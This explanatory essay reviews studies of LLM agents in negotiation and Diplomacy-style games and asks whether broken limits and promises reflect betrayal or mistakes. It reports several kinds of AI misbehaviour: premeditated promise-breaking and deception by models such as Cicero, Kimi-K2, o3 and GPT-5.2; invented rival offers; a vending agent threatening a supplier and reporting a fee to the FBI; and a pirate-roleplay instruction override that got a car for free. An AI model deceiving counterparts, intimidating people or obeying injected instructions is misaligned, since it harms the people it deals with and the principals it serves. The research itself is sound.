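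When no deal was possible, the models almost never agreed to one. Qwen3.6-Plus did so once in 600 negotiations, and the others never did. This result is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons.

One reason a broken limit may not lead to a false agreement is that the counterpart can refuse the offer. Suppose a seller needs at least 100 and a programmed buyer can pay at most 90. If the seller offers 95, it breaks its own limit by 5, but the buyer refuses. A false agreement requires the seller to offer or accept 90 or less.

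The other is that whenever the counterpart has made an offer, the harness calculates what the model would gain or lose by accepting it and includes the result in the model's input. The near-zero rate therefore shows that models don't accept a loss when the prompt labels it as one, but it gives little evidence of whether they would notice the loss themselves.

A model can also avoid a bad deal without detecting that no good one exists. The share of impossible negotiations that a model ended by rejecting ranged from 6% to 100% across models. In the rest, the counterpart nearly always walked away or time ran out. Continuing to negotiate may be sensible, because the other side's limit is hidden from the model and, in the main test, the model earns nothing whether it leaves early or late. But a person reading the logs might see a model that rarely rejects as aggressive, since it keeps pressing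 for a price that the other side can't pay.

Breaking a limit is poor evidence that a model is generous. GLM-5.1 kept a larger share of the gains than any other model when a deal was possible, but it sometimes went past its own limit when none was. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro conceded quickly when a deal was possible but held its limit when none was. If generosity caused the violations, the model that concedes most should also break its limit most.

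### Why do the models earn less than they could?

Zhang and colleagues also computed how well perfect play could do in their simulator, using a program they call the oracle. The oracle is given the formulas that drive the counterpart. After every move, it updates its estimates of the counterpart's hidden limit, urgency and stance by Bayes' rule, and it chooses its action by working backwards from the last round. It is optimal only against this counterpart, so its strategy might do poorly against people.

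To find out what kept the models below this ceiling, they repeated the negotiations with different amounts of help:

- *Base:* the model has to work out the counterpart's hidden traits from its prices and messages.
- *Posterior:* each round, the model also gets a summary of the correct estimates, including the counterpart's likely limit and the probability of each stance.
- *Revealed:* the model gets the counterpart's actual limit, urgency and stance.

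If U is the average gain in each condition and U\* is the optimal program's average gain, the gap can be written as

U\* − U(base) = [U(posterior) − U(base)] + [U(revealed) − U(posterior)] + [U\* − U(revealed)]

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is always true. Zhang and colleagues call the three bracketed differences inference, uncertainty and control. Inference is the model's gain from correct estimates, uncertainty is the further gain from replacing those estimates with the truth, and control is the shortfall that remains even then.

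Suppose a model earns 10 on its own, 11 when given the correct estimates and 15 when given the truth, while the optimal program earns 20. Inference then accounts for 1 of the gap of 10 between the model and the program, uncertainty for 4 and control for 5.

The results differ greatly between models. The shares in each row below add up to 100% of that model's gap. The control shares for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 and the uncertainty share for GPT-4o-mini are 100% minus the other shares in the row.

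| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini barely benefited from learning the counterpart's actual limit, and the correct estimates made it do slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that weaker models struggle to act on what they know, while stronger ones struggle to decide under uncertainty. Other results suggest that knowing more doesn't automatically lead to better offers. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about its counterparts but earned only a middling share of the gains. The leading models' beliefs didn't become more accurate over the ten rounds, and some became less accurate.

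The two shares may not measure what their labels suggest, because a model in the revealed condition learns the counterpart's actual traits and the optimal program never does. That advantage can explain how Claude Opus 4.7 outperformed the optimal program and so had a negative control share. A control share near zero is therefore weak evidence of skilful play, since a model may play badly and make up for it by knowing the counterpart's traits. A large uncertainty share may just mean that the model can use private information when it is given some, as any good negotiator could.

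But the program has information about how an aggressive counterpart reacts to each kind of offer, while the model is given only the label "aggressive". So part of the control share may reflect the model's missing information about the simulator rather than how well it carries out a plan.

#### Poor play or a taste for hard bargaining?

The control share also can't separate ability from preference. A seller that knows the buyer's limit is 100 might demand 99.5 and refuse to move because it wants to win, or offer 95 because it considers an even split fair. Either choice can earn less than the optimal program, as can an offer from a model that doesn't know what to ask for, and all three shortfalls would add to the control share. Zhang and colleagues gave the models a limit to respect and otherwise left their bargaining behaviour open, so a model that preferred even splits wasn't necessarily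 failing at its task.

A model's deal rate and its gains per deal help show whether it bargains poorly or has a different goal. A model that prefers hard bargaining should close fewer deals but get better terms, and one that prefers generosity should do the opposite. GPT-4o-mini did badly on both measures, so poor play is the better explanation. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro is harder to interpret because it closed nearly every deal and kept about half the gains, which could come from weak bargaining or a preference for even splits. Telling it to maximise its own profit would help distinguish the two, because that changes its goal without changing its ability.

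The effect of the counterpart's wording is just as ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues compared counterparts that used the same pricing formulas but differed in whether their messages accurately signaled their stance. All 13 models earned less when the messages were informative. The researchers interpret this as a failure to use cues, with friendly messages leading the models to concede too much. But a negotiator that values reciprocity might well answer friendliness with a better offer, even if it understood the situation perfectly.

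### When a negotiator has to work out its own limit

In the main test, the limit is a single number in the prompt, so the buyer's missing spare parts and the seller's forgotten delivery cost could hardly occur. Zhang and colleagues' "commerce mode" comes closer to those cases. A merchant buys n units at price p, resells each for v, pays a cost c to fulfil each order and has a fixed overhead h. Its profit is

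n(v − p − c) − h

If walking away pays nothing, the merchant breaks even at p = v − c − h/n. With ten units, a resale value of 120 per unit, a fulfilment cost of 15 per unit and a total overhead of 50, the break-even price is 120 − 15 − 5 = 100 per unit. A merchant that forgets the overhead will think it can pay 105, and one that forgets the fulfilment cost will think it can pay 115. If walking away is worth 50 in total, the correct limit drops to 95.

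Across 192 such scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, compared with $48,776 for the best fixed rule. In the scenarios where a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 29% of the available profit, the rule missed 50%, and GPT-4o-mini missed 80%.

GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of the scenarios and lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed. Some of the exits were probably correct, since not every scenario allowed a profitable deal, but Zhang and colleagues describe the model as both overcautious and miscalibrated. A badly calculated limit can explain both the exits and the losses better than toughness or generosity alone, because it will sometimes be too strict and sometimes too loose.

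GPT-4o-mini never broke its limit in the main test, where the prompt stated it, so its loss-making deals in commerce mode are unlikely to come from indifference to losing money. A plausible reason is that it had to combine several numbers to work out its profit. It is less clear how often the leading models overpay in commerce mode, because a missed profit can come from a loss, a poor price or an unnecessary exit.

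Zhang and colleagues also linked commerce negotiations into longer sessions in which the merchant had a cash balance and paid for each period and each round of talking. The five strongest models survived every session and ended with between $380 and $443. Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in one of its four sessions, and GPT-4o-mini in half of its sessions. A merchant can go bankrupt without exceeding a budget on purpose, because a run of slightly bad prices, needless exits or overly long negotiations is enough to use up its cash. With so few sessions, Grok 4.20's one bankruptcy may also have been bad luck.

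Offers with several parts make the calculation even harder. Suppose the seller with a limit of 90 also has to pay 5 for each year of warranty, and the buyer offers 97 for a deal with a two-year warranty. After the warranty cost, the offer is worth 87 and the seller should refuse, but a model that only compares 97 with 90 will accept. A program that generates the offers would avoid this mistake. TERMS-Bench can't measure how often models make this mistake because its negotiations are only about price. Zhang and colleagues name negotiations over several issues as a next step.

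#### An early example with human buyers

*Negotiating with LLMs* (Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse, 2023) gives an early example of a model that accepted a very low offer despite doing the arithmetic correctly. Visitors to a public event haggled over a used car with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which opened at $45,000. In one of the 41 negotiations, the model was asking for $40,000 when the buyer proposed $2,000 upfront and $100 a month for two years. The model added this up to $4,400 and agreed. It seems not to have compared the total with its own asking price.

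Other failures had different causes. One buyer got two separate discounts by pasting in the same complaint about a missing airbag twice. Another got the car for free by telling the model to ignore its instructions and play a kind-hearted pirate. In that case the model had started following the buyer's instructions instead of the seller's, though giving away a car looks extremely generous.

About 10% of participants got a price below the $10,000 to $50,000 range that the prompt gave as the market price for similar cars. The prompt never set a limit, so these deals didn't strictly break one. Its instructions were to maximise the price, negotiate hard and agree on a fair price, which are partly conflicting goals.

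The same model could also look stubborn. It told one buyer that $40,000 was its final offer and refused to lower it when the buyer offered $20,000. Buyers commonly gave up after two or more such refusals, and Schneider and colleagues suggest that a lower price might have led to a deal. The model could therefore refuse a reasonable offer from one person and accept $4,400 from another, and a fixed preference for toughness or generosity does not easily explain both.

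### Extreme prices between copies of one model

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared how language models and people negotiate the sale of a house. The asking price was $240,000, the seller's limit was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000. Four small OpenAI models each negotiated against themselves 100 times. The human results came from an earlier study of the same sale.

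Shah and colleagues described how each side's offers changed over time by fitting an S-shaped curve:

offer at turn x = d + b · tanh(ax − c)

Here d is the centre of the curve, b is half the total distance the negotiator moves, a sets how quickly it moves and c sets when. From this, they calculated a rigidity index, 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the number of rounds and 1.32/|a| is the length of the stretch in which the offers change fastest. An index near 1 means the negotiator makes its concessions in a short burst and otherwise hardly moves, while an index near 0 means it concedes steadily throughout.

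In ordinary-language negotiations, people settled at a median of $230,000, exactly in the middle. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, o4-mini at $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500. Human buyers had a rigidity index of 0.64, compared with 0.008 for GPT-4.1-mini buyers.

In Shah and colleagues' formula, d is the centre of the curve, so the safer conclusion is that the models' buyers made offers centred on about $225,000. Shah and colleagues call d the "anchor" and treat it as the opening offer, so they conclude that these buyers open at the seller's limit. But the human buyers' median anchor is slightly higher than the human sellers', which would be strange if anchors were opening offers.

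At $225,000, the seller gains nothing from the sale. GPT-4o-mini was both the seller and the buyer, which took the entire gain. A general taste for generosity or toughness should affect both roles, so neither explains a price at one end of the range. Shah and colleagues' simpler explanation is that some of the models' sellers revealed their limit early, against their instructions. A buyer that knows the seller will accept $225,000 has little reason to pay more.

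They then varied the outside offers and time pressure for one or both sides. This made little difference to the price. When the prompt included details about the house and its neighbourhood, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano's was always between $233,800 and $235,000. For GPT-4.1-mini, removing those details changed the price more than any change in bargaining power did. Its median price was between $230,000 and $233,800 with the details and $225,000 without them, whichever side was stronger. If the models had been trying to press their advantage, the price should have moved further in favour of the stronger side.

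Shah and colleagues tested four small models from one company, which is too few to establish their further claim that better models don't negotiate better. The TERMS-Bench results suggest that they do. GPT-4o-mini, which was in both studies, reached 22% of the optimal program's result in TERMS-Bench, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76%.

Some of the models also claimed to have alternatives that didn't exist. In the conversations without changes in bargaining power, o4-mini did this 7% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5% and people 3%. Shah and colleagues count this as deception. A person who invents a rival offer is almost certainly bluffing, but a language model might also state something false without meaning to mislead. The models invented alternatives more often when the prompt left out the details about the house. They may have been filling gaps in what they knew, but a negotiator with no facts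 to argue from also has more reason to bluff.

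## When a model breaks an agreement, did it betray or forget?

The negotiations described so far ended once the two sides settled on a price. Agents often have to carry out the agreement afterward, and they can fail at that too. Researchers have studied this with the board game Diplomacy, where players depend on each other's promises but nothing enforces them.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in 1901 and compete for territory. Meta, which built a system called Cicero to play the game, explains that players negotiate in private, one-to-one conversations and that no agreement is binding. They then write their orders secretly, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and fleets can also carry armies across water. All units are equally strong, so one attacker can't dislodge one defender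 unless another unit supports it, making it two against one.

Suppose Germany wants to use its army in the Ruhr to take Belgium from England. France has an army next door in Picardy and promises to support the attack. When the players see the orders, the French army has held and the German attack has failed. There are several possible reasons:

- France never meant to help and wanted Germany to waste its turn.
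- France meant to help, then noticed a threat to Paris and kept its army back without telling Germany.
- France forgot, because its promise was missing from the prompt in which it wrote its orders.
- France named its army in Paris instead of the one in Picardy. Paris doesn't border Belgium, so the order was illegal and both armies held.
- France only suggested a joint attack and Germany never replied, but a researcher's software counted the suggestion as a promise.

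In the first two cases, France knowingly broke its word, although only the first promise was a lie from the start. The forgotten promise and the illegal order are capability failures. In the last case, there was no agreement to break.

### How often do models break promises in Diplomacy?

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a harness that lets language models play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. They used two copies of GPT-4o as judges to track promises made by Kimi-K2, Mistral-Small, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, each of which played France in eight games.

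The first judge looked for promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. Defence covered non-aggression pacts and offers of protection, neutrality meant staying out of a conflict, offence meant a joint attack, and support meant helping another power's units or diplomatic position. If there were several possible promises, Duffy and colleagues kept the one the judge was most confident about. The second judge compared that promise with France's next set of orders. Attacking a partner or failing to provide promised help counted as breaking a promise.

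On average, the models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi-K2) of their promises. The table shows the share of each type of promise that each model broke and, in parentheses, the share of the model's promises that were of that type.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% (14.7%) | 10.4% (41.8%) | 59.8% (25.2%) | 65.8% (18.3%) |
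| Qwen3 | 34.1% (7.9%) | 25.3% (48.8%) | 62.3% (25.6%) | 74.4% (17.7%) |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% (27.8%) | 23.2% (31.9%) | 78.1% (5.4%) | 76.0% (35.0%) |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% (13.3%) | 29.9% (30.4%) | 61.6% (47.9%) | 71.8% (8.4%) |

All four models broke promises of offence and support far more often than other kinds of promises. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand the strategic downsides of keeping a promise, and that they keep easy promises and break those that would limit their freedom.

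#### What a failed order does to a promise

The same pattern could arise more simply, without any strategy. If France ordered every unit to hold on every turn, it would break every promise to support an ally or join an attack and keep every promise to stay neutral, so it would appear to understand strategic cost.

Models playing Diplomacy sometimes hold by accident. In Duffy and colleagues' main benchmark, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders as invalid, depending on the model. The harness prompts the model to try again and, if that fails, enters a hold by default. An accidental hold therefore breaks a promise to support another player, but it usually does no harm if the promise was to stay neutral.

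Models also issue hold orders. In a separate test with the simplest prompt, 58.9% of Mistral-Small's orders were holds. A model with this habit will often fail to help its allies, regardless of its stance toward them.

The harness also makes promised support unusually difficult. The prompt lists each unit's legal moves and the ways it can support the player's own units, but a model has to work out from the map how to support another power's units. France could copy the order to hold in Picardy from a list, but it would have to write the order to support Germany without one. The error rate for promised support is therefore probably higher than the overall 6% to 14%.

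Even so, invalid orders can't plausibly explain most of the broken promises. If support and offence promises failed because of invalid orders 14% of the time, the rate for orders in general, that would account for less than a quarter of even the lowest broken-promise rate in those two columns, 59.8%. A joint attack may need several orders, which raises the risk. But with three orders, each with an independent 14% chance of being invalid, at least one would fail 36% of the time (1 − 0.86³), which is still well short of 60%.

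Invalid orders do even less to explain why the models differ. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi-K2 broke similar shares of their offence and support promises, but Kimi-K2 broke 49.3% of its defence promises and 29.9% of its neutrality promises, compared with 18.9% and 10.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A hold can't break a non-aggression pact; a model normally has to submit a legal order to attack or to help an attacker. Kimi-K2's broken pacts are therefore better evidence of deliberate defection than its missing support, although it could also have forgotten a pact and attacked.

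#### What else could be behind the broken promises?

The judges may have wrongly counted some statements as broken promises. The first judge's instructions treat phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements, so a proposal that nobody accepted could count as one. The instructions also include conditional promises, which France doesn't break if the other side fails to meet the condition. Because the second judge looks only at the next set of orders, it could treat "I'll support you next year" as broken this year.

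Duffy and colleagues checked the judging on 50 messages with three versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how much randomness they used. The versions agreed 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.5:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 84% observed agreement, a kappa of 0.5 implies that about 68% agreement would have occurred by chance. This is moderate reliability at best. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, so a check against human judges would be more informative.

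Forgetting is also possible. After the negotiations, each model writes a summary for its own later use. According to the prompt, the full conversation won't be available when the model writes its orders, so it could lose any agreement it leaves out of the summary. However, the general template for the game situation has a space for the round's messages, so the models may have seen them again.

Finally, the instructions give models a reason to break promises on purpose. France's goal is to control 18 supply centres, the provinces that count toward victory, and the prompt includes advice to "expand aggressively" and avoid passive holds. Duffy and colleagues' rates don't show how much of the promise-breaking came from each of these causes.

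One way to find out would be to reduce the order errors and measure the broken promises again. Duffy and colleagues have already found prompt changes that reduce the errors. They replayed single turns many times with Devstral-Small controlling every power. A short, repeated list of legal moves increased the share of successful orders, and so did leaving out the history of earlier orders. An explanation of support with twelve examples also helped, but mostly with moves and hardly at all with support orders. All three changes together worked best. If the models kept many more support promises with the improved prompt, much of the apparent betrayal was probably due to mistakes.

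They also tried prompts that pushed models to play more aggressively. These cut Mistral-Small's holds from 58.9% of orders to 24.1% and raised the success of its support orders by 18%. Such prompts would be a poor choice for this test because they change both the model's aims and its performance. For example, one tells the model to support its own attacks before those of its allies.

### Did Cicero plan its betrayals?

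The same question came up about Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022. Cicero combines a language model with a separate planner that chooses moves. It bases its messages on the planned moves, so a message should be true when Cicero sends it. But if the planner later finds a better move, Cicero breaks the promise it made in the message.

Meta's researchers described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful", and one of them wrote that it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) use transcripts of Cicero's games to dispute this. They accept that Meta tried to make Cicero honest and argue that it learned to deceive anyway.

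Park and colleagues' strongest example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England protection if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it planned the attack before it made the promise.

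The order of events counts against a simple change of mind. The evidence would be stronger if combined with the moves the planner had chosen at the time of each message. If the planner had already chosen the invasion when Cicero reassured England, the message was false when Cicero sent it. If the planner had briefly switched to defending England, the message was sincere, but the plan behind it didn't last. Another possibility is that the language model wrote something that didn't match the plan.

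Park and colleagues' definition of deception doesn't depend on which of these happened. They count any systematic creation of false beliefs in others that serves a goal other than the truth, whether or not the system itself has beliefs or desires. This works for deciding whether to trust Cicero, since England loses the North Sea in every case, but it is less useful for deciding what to fix.

Another of their examples looks more like distrust. Playing Austria, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to attack first. But Cicero gave this reason only after the attack, when it also had an incentive to sound reasonable.

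In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often Cicero broke its word in 24 new games with people. They trained software to turn messages into specific moves and counted a commitment as broken if the sender's final orders didn't include the promised move. Cicero broke commitments to people in 0.76% of its messages. People broke commitments in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and 1.5% of those to each other.

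These rates don't refute Park and colleagues, who needed only clear examples to show that Cicero could deceive. They also aren't comparable with the 35% to 51% found by Duffy and colleagues, which are shares of promises rather than of all messages. The detector was also unreliable. Its precision was 0.51, so about half of the commitments it flagged as broken weren't, and it missed broader promises, such as alliances. Cicero may have kept its word more often than people did, but the detector's limits could explain part of the difference.

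Wongkamjan and colleagues note that a broken commitment can be an honest mistake, but that a player who claims to have typed the wrong order may be lying to cover up a betrayal. An excuse is therefore poor evidence of a capability failure. An order that the game engine rejected is better evidence, because a player faking the mistake would have had to get the order wrong on purpose.

### When the accusation is the mistake

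The people in these games were poor judges of who was lying. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies but only 7.1% of other people's, even though the detector found fewer broken commitments by Cicero. They knew a computer was playing, which may have made them suspicious. They did no better with each other. Of the 162 messages between people that the recipients marked as lies, the senders had marked only five as lies.

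Language-model agents also accuse others of breaches that never happened. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2 and ordered stock by e-mail from simulated suppliers, whose replies GPT-4o wrote.

The most common failure began when the agent read the expected delivery date in a supplier's confirmation and assumed that the goods had arrived as soon as that day began. The delivery might come later in the day, so the agent got an error when it tried to stock the machine that morning. It could have recovered by waiting for the e-mail confirming the delivery or by checking the inventory again.

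In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory only once, before the delivery came, and wrongly concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then e-mailed the supplier every day, first giving 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually one second's notice. It threatened the supplier with "total legal destruction" and demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

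The supplier had kept its side of the deal, and the agent seems to have believed its own accusation. Probably neither side was acting in bad faith, though a reader who saw only the e-mails would conclude that at least one was. The agent's hostility came from a capability failure, but a human supplier would still have had to deal with it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the test on average, made a similar mistake in its shortest run. It tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived, announced that it was closing the business and then noticed that it was still paying the $2 fee. It reported the fee to the FBI as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". The fee was part of the rules, and the agent had no way to close the business.

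Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that limited memory caused these failures, although the agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens (pieces of text) of their history. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day sales stopped and the average day the memory filled up was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Haiku's sales stopped on day 8 on average, but its memory didn't fill up until day 32, so the relevant e-mails were probably still in view when the trouble began. In a test with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse.

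The problem seems to have been that the agents settled on an explanation and rarely checked it. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent did recover after insisting for hundreds of messages that the business had failed. It noticed that the delivery e-mail had arrived after it had tried to stock the machine, so it restocked and began selling again.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the episodes don't show how often current models make such accusations. According to *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents on larger vending operations, a later version of Vending-Bench lasts a simulated year and has an arena in which several agents compete. A false accusation in that arena could reach another agent, which might retaliate.

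### How can an experimenter tell a betrayal from a lapse?

The simplest test for a forgotten promise is to ask France, just before it writes its orders, "What have you promised Germany this turn?" The experimenter should put the question to a separate copy of the conversation, because asking it in the game itself would remind France of the promise. If the copy can't answer, forgetting is a good explanation. If it answers correctly, France had the information but may still not have recalled it when writing the order.

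The experimenter can then replay the turn with the promise restated next to the request for orders. If France now supports Germany, it had probably overlooked the promise before. But the reminder can also suggest that the experimenter wants the promise kept. Adding that France is free to keep or break it would reduce this pressure. If France still holds, even though it could easily give the support order, forgetting is no longer a good explanation.

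*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included such a reminder. Five agents played six simple games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose its real action. The prompt for that final choice repeated the agent's plan and announcement, so the agent could hardly have forgotten them.

The agents often didn't do what they had announced. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners choose a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill equally. If all choose the cheap dish, each gains 3. If one switches to the expensive dish, that diner gains 6.8 and the others gain 1.8 each. If all switch, each gains 2. GPT-5.2 departed from its announced choice 96.7% of the time in this game. In the Weakest Link game, where the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, GPT-5.2 did so 15.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6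 never did.

#### Comparing the plan with the promise

The private plans help separate planned deceit from a change of mind. Shi and colleagues call a breach premeditated if the agent's plan already differed from its announcement, and calculate

premeditation rate = breaches with a different plan / all breaches

In the games with the most promise-breaking, more than 90% of breaches were premeditated. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player accepts a lower payoff. Only 4.5% of its breaches there were premeditated. It may have promised to volunteer and then changed its mind after others offered.

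Shi and colleagues acknowledge that these plans, like the private notes discussed earlier, may not show how a model reached its decision. Their prompt may also have encouraged deceit by asking separately what the agent planned to do and what it would say in public, which suggests that the two might differ.

Diplomacy agents leave similar evidence. In Duffy and colleagues' harness, each model must summarise the moves it has agreed to and state whether it intends to carry them out. If France writes that it intends to help Germany and then submits an illegal support order, that would point to a capability failure, while a stated intention to let Germany fail would point to betrayal. Sorting the broken promises this way would largely separate betrayals from mistakes, which the overall rates do not.

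In one game, Kimi-K2 played France and demanded that Italy withdraw two armies in return for peace. Italy complied, and France invaded about a year and a half later in game time. Kimi-K2 wrote in its private diary that an army in Tuscany was "positioned to threaten Italy" and that moving it to Rome would disrupt Italy's defences. The attack was clearly intentional, but the passage that Duffy and colleagues quote doesn't mention the agreement, so it doesn't prove that the model remembered it. An entry by OpenAI's o3 seems clearer. According to Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy*, which calls the model "ChatGPT 3.0", o3 wrote that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse".

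A model's past behaviour can also help distinguish betrayal from forgetting. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* describes simulated nuclear crises in which Claude almost always did what it had signalled while the stakes were low, but went further than its stated intentions as the conflict grew. Claude could match its actions to its words in the early rounds, so inability is a weak explanation for the later mismatch. The pattern appeared only in scenarios without a deadline, and the article interprets it as a deliberate effort to build trust and then exploit it. But a model that reacted to each new threat without a long-term plan might behave similarly.

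#### Checking who gained

A breach that benefits the agent is more suspicious than one that hurts it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, used this idea to sort the promises that nine models broke in one-round versions of the same games. They assigned each model a promise and told it what the others had promised. They then calculated who would gain or lose from what the model actually did if everyone else kept their word.

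Suppose three agents fish in a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total, leaving everyone with nothing. If each has promised to catch two, one of them can break its promise and take five without harming anyone, since the total is then exactly nine. If each has promised to catch three, an agent that breaks its promise and takes five brings the total to eleven, and everyone, including that agent, ends up with nothing.

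The models broke 56.6% of their promises overall. They took 72.9% of their chances to gain without harming the group and 38.4% of their chances to gain at its expense. They also chose actions that helped neither themselves nor the group in 19.3% of the cases where they could. Many of these were in the lake game, where agents caught more than the lake could sustain. Shi and colleagues regard them as apparent errors about the threshold. But an agent might also have gambled that the others would catch less than they had promised, so a loss doesn't prove a mistake.

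Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the models' explanations for breaking their promises. For most models, most of these explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. But the prompt displayed the promise and asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could easily have noticed the breach without mentioning it. It may also have given little weight to a promise it hadn't made itself.

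Checking who gained also shows that some broken promises are harmless or even cooperative. In the repeated Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama-4-Maverick agents broke their word 98.4% of the time, usually by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Each earned 2.99 on average, almost the full 3 available from cooperation.

A single Llama-4-Maverick agent among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents earned 0.02 per round when it announced first, while the others earned 2.62. It tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but they then ordered the expensive one. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama-4-Maverick treated the others' announcements as commitments, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 treated their own as nonbinding. The rules didn't specify which interpretation was right, so some of these apparent betrayals may have been disagreements about what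 an announcement meant. They propose testing this by stating its meaning in the instructions. If Claude Opus 4.6 still announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one after reading that announcements were binding promises, misunderstanding would be a much weaker explanation.

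## What happens when the software cannot read an agent's move?

When a harness can't find a legal move in an agent's reply, it may enter a default action, such as a hold order in Diplomacy. The choice of default, and how often the harness uses it, can make the same agents look cooperative or hostile.

### From reply to record

Suppose an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma has to answer "cooperate" or "defect". A typical harness handles its reply like this:

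1. *Generation:* the model writes a reply, up to a maximum length.
2. *Extraction:* a parser searches the reply for the move.
3. *Legality check:* the harness checks whether the rules allow that move.
4. *Retry:* if it finds no legal move, the harness asks again.
5. *Default action:* if the retries fail too, the harness enters a move itself.
6. *Record:* the harness logs the move and shows it to the other agents.

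A model that reasons at length may reach its token limit before it gives its move, which can make it look less capable than it is. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, asked GPT-5.4 to predict an opponent in a hide-and-seek game and gave it the exact rules the opponent followed. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, GPT-5.4 gave a usable answer in only 23 of 60 cases, and the other 37 replies reached the limit first. With 32,768 tokens, all 60 answers were usable and 49 were almost exactly right.

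A reply can also arrive late or not at all. In a turn-based game, this may only mean that the provider's server was busy. In the real-time mode of *GameWorld* (2026), a set of video games for testing agents, the game keeps running while the model reasons, so a slow reply is a capability failure.

Refusals cause a different problem, because the model has made a choice, but not one of the options offered. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) asked models to judge donors as good or bad. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often gave no readable answer because it declined on ethical grounds, while Llama 2 13B usually failed because it added long explanations containing both words. If a harness records the same default for both, its data won't distinguish between these failures.

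A parser can also extract the wrong move without raising an error, for example by taking the first number or action word in a reply. The harness in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), a study of coordination games, does not infer moves from keywords. If a reply is not in the required format, the harness prompts the agent once more and excludes the round if that fails.

Few illegal moves are format errors. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game where players see only part of the map, the engine rejected 5.6% of actions. Only 14 of the 295 rejected actions named an action type that didn't exist. About 58% of the rejections happened because players lost track of the map, for example by giving orders to a unit they no longer had.

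#### Retries help some models more than others

According to *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), a harness typically adds the failed move and an error message to the transcript before it prompts the model again, and models can get stuck repeating that move.

In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026), 12 models played Chinese chess endgames. In one version, the models saw the board only at the start and had to keep track of it afterwards. The four strongest models recovered from at least 88% of their rejected moves, while Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 recovered from fewer than 5%. In a social dilemma where a rejected move counts as defection by default, a gap like this would make the weaker models look less cooperative.

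Some of the rejected moves also resulted from a faulty prompt. The instructions for this version described the standard opening position, although every game started from an endgame. Of the first-turn moves that the harness rejected, 70.5% would have been legal only from the opening. In this version, 27.6% of games ended in a loss from invalid or missing moves, compared with 2.7% in the version that kept showing the board.

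Software can read a move correctly and still record the result wrongly. A bug in the same harness labelled 6,034 checkmates as stalemates. The mislabelling didn't change who won, but the software also told the players after every move that nobody was in check, which may have affected how they played.

### Which way does each default bias the result?

| After a failed reply, the harness enters | Effect on measured cooperation |
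|---|---|
| Defect | Lowers it |
| Cooperate | Raises it |
| A random legal move | Pulls it toward the share of cooperative moves on the menu, which is 50% in a Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Hold or pass | Depends on the game: taking nothing from a shared stock looks restrained, while paying nothing into a shared fund looks selfish |
| Forfeit | Cuts the game short, which can look like walking out |
| Nothing, and excludes the round or game | Adds no false moves, but may leave out the situations the agent found hardest |

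Two recent studies of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma record a move as defection if the software still cannot read it after a set number of retries. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao et al., 2026) allows one retry. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh et al., 2026) allows two and requires that these default defections make up no more than 2% of decisions in each collection run.

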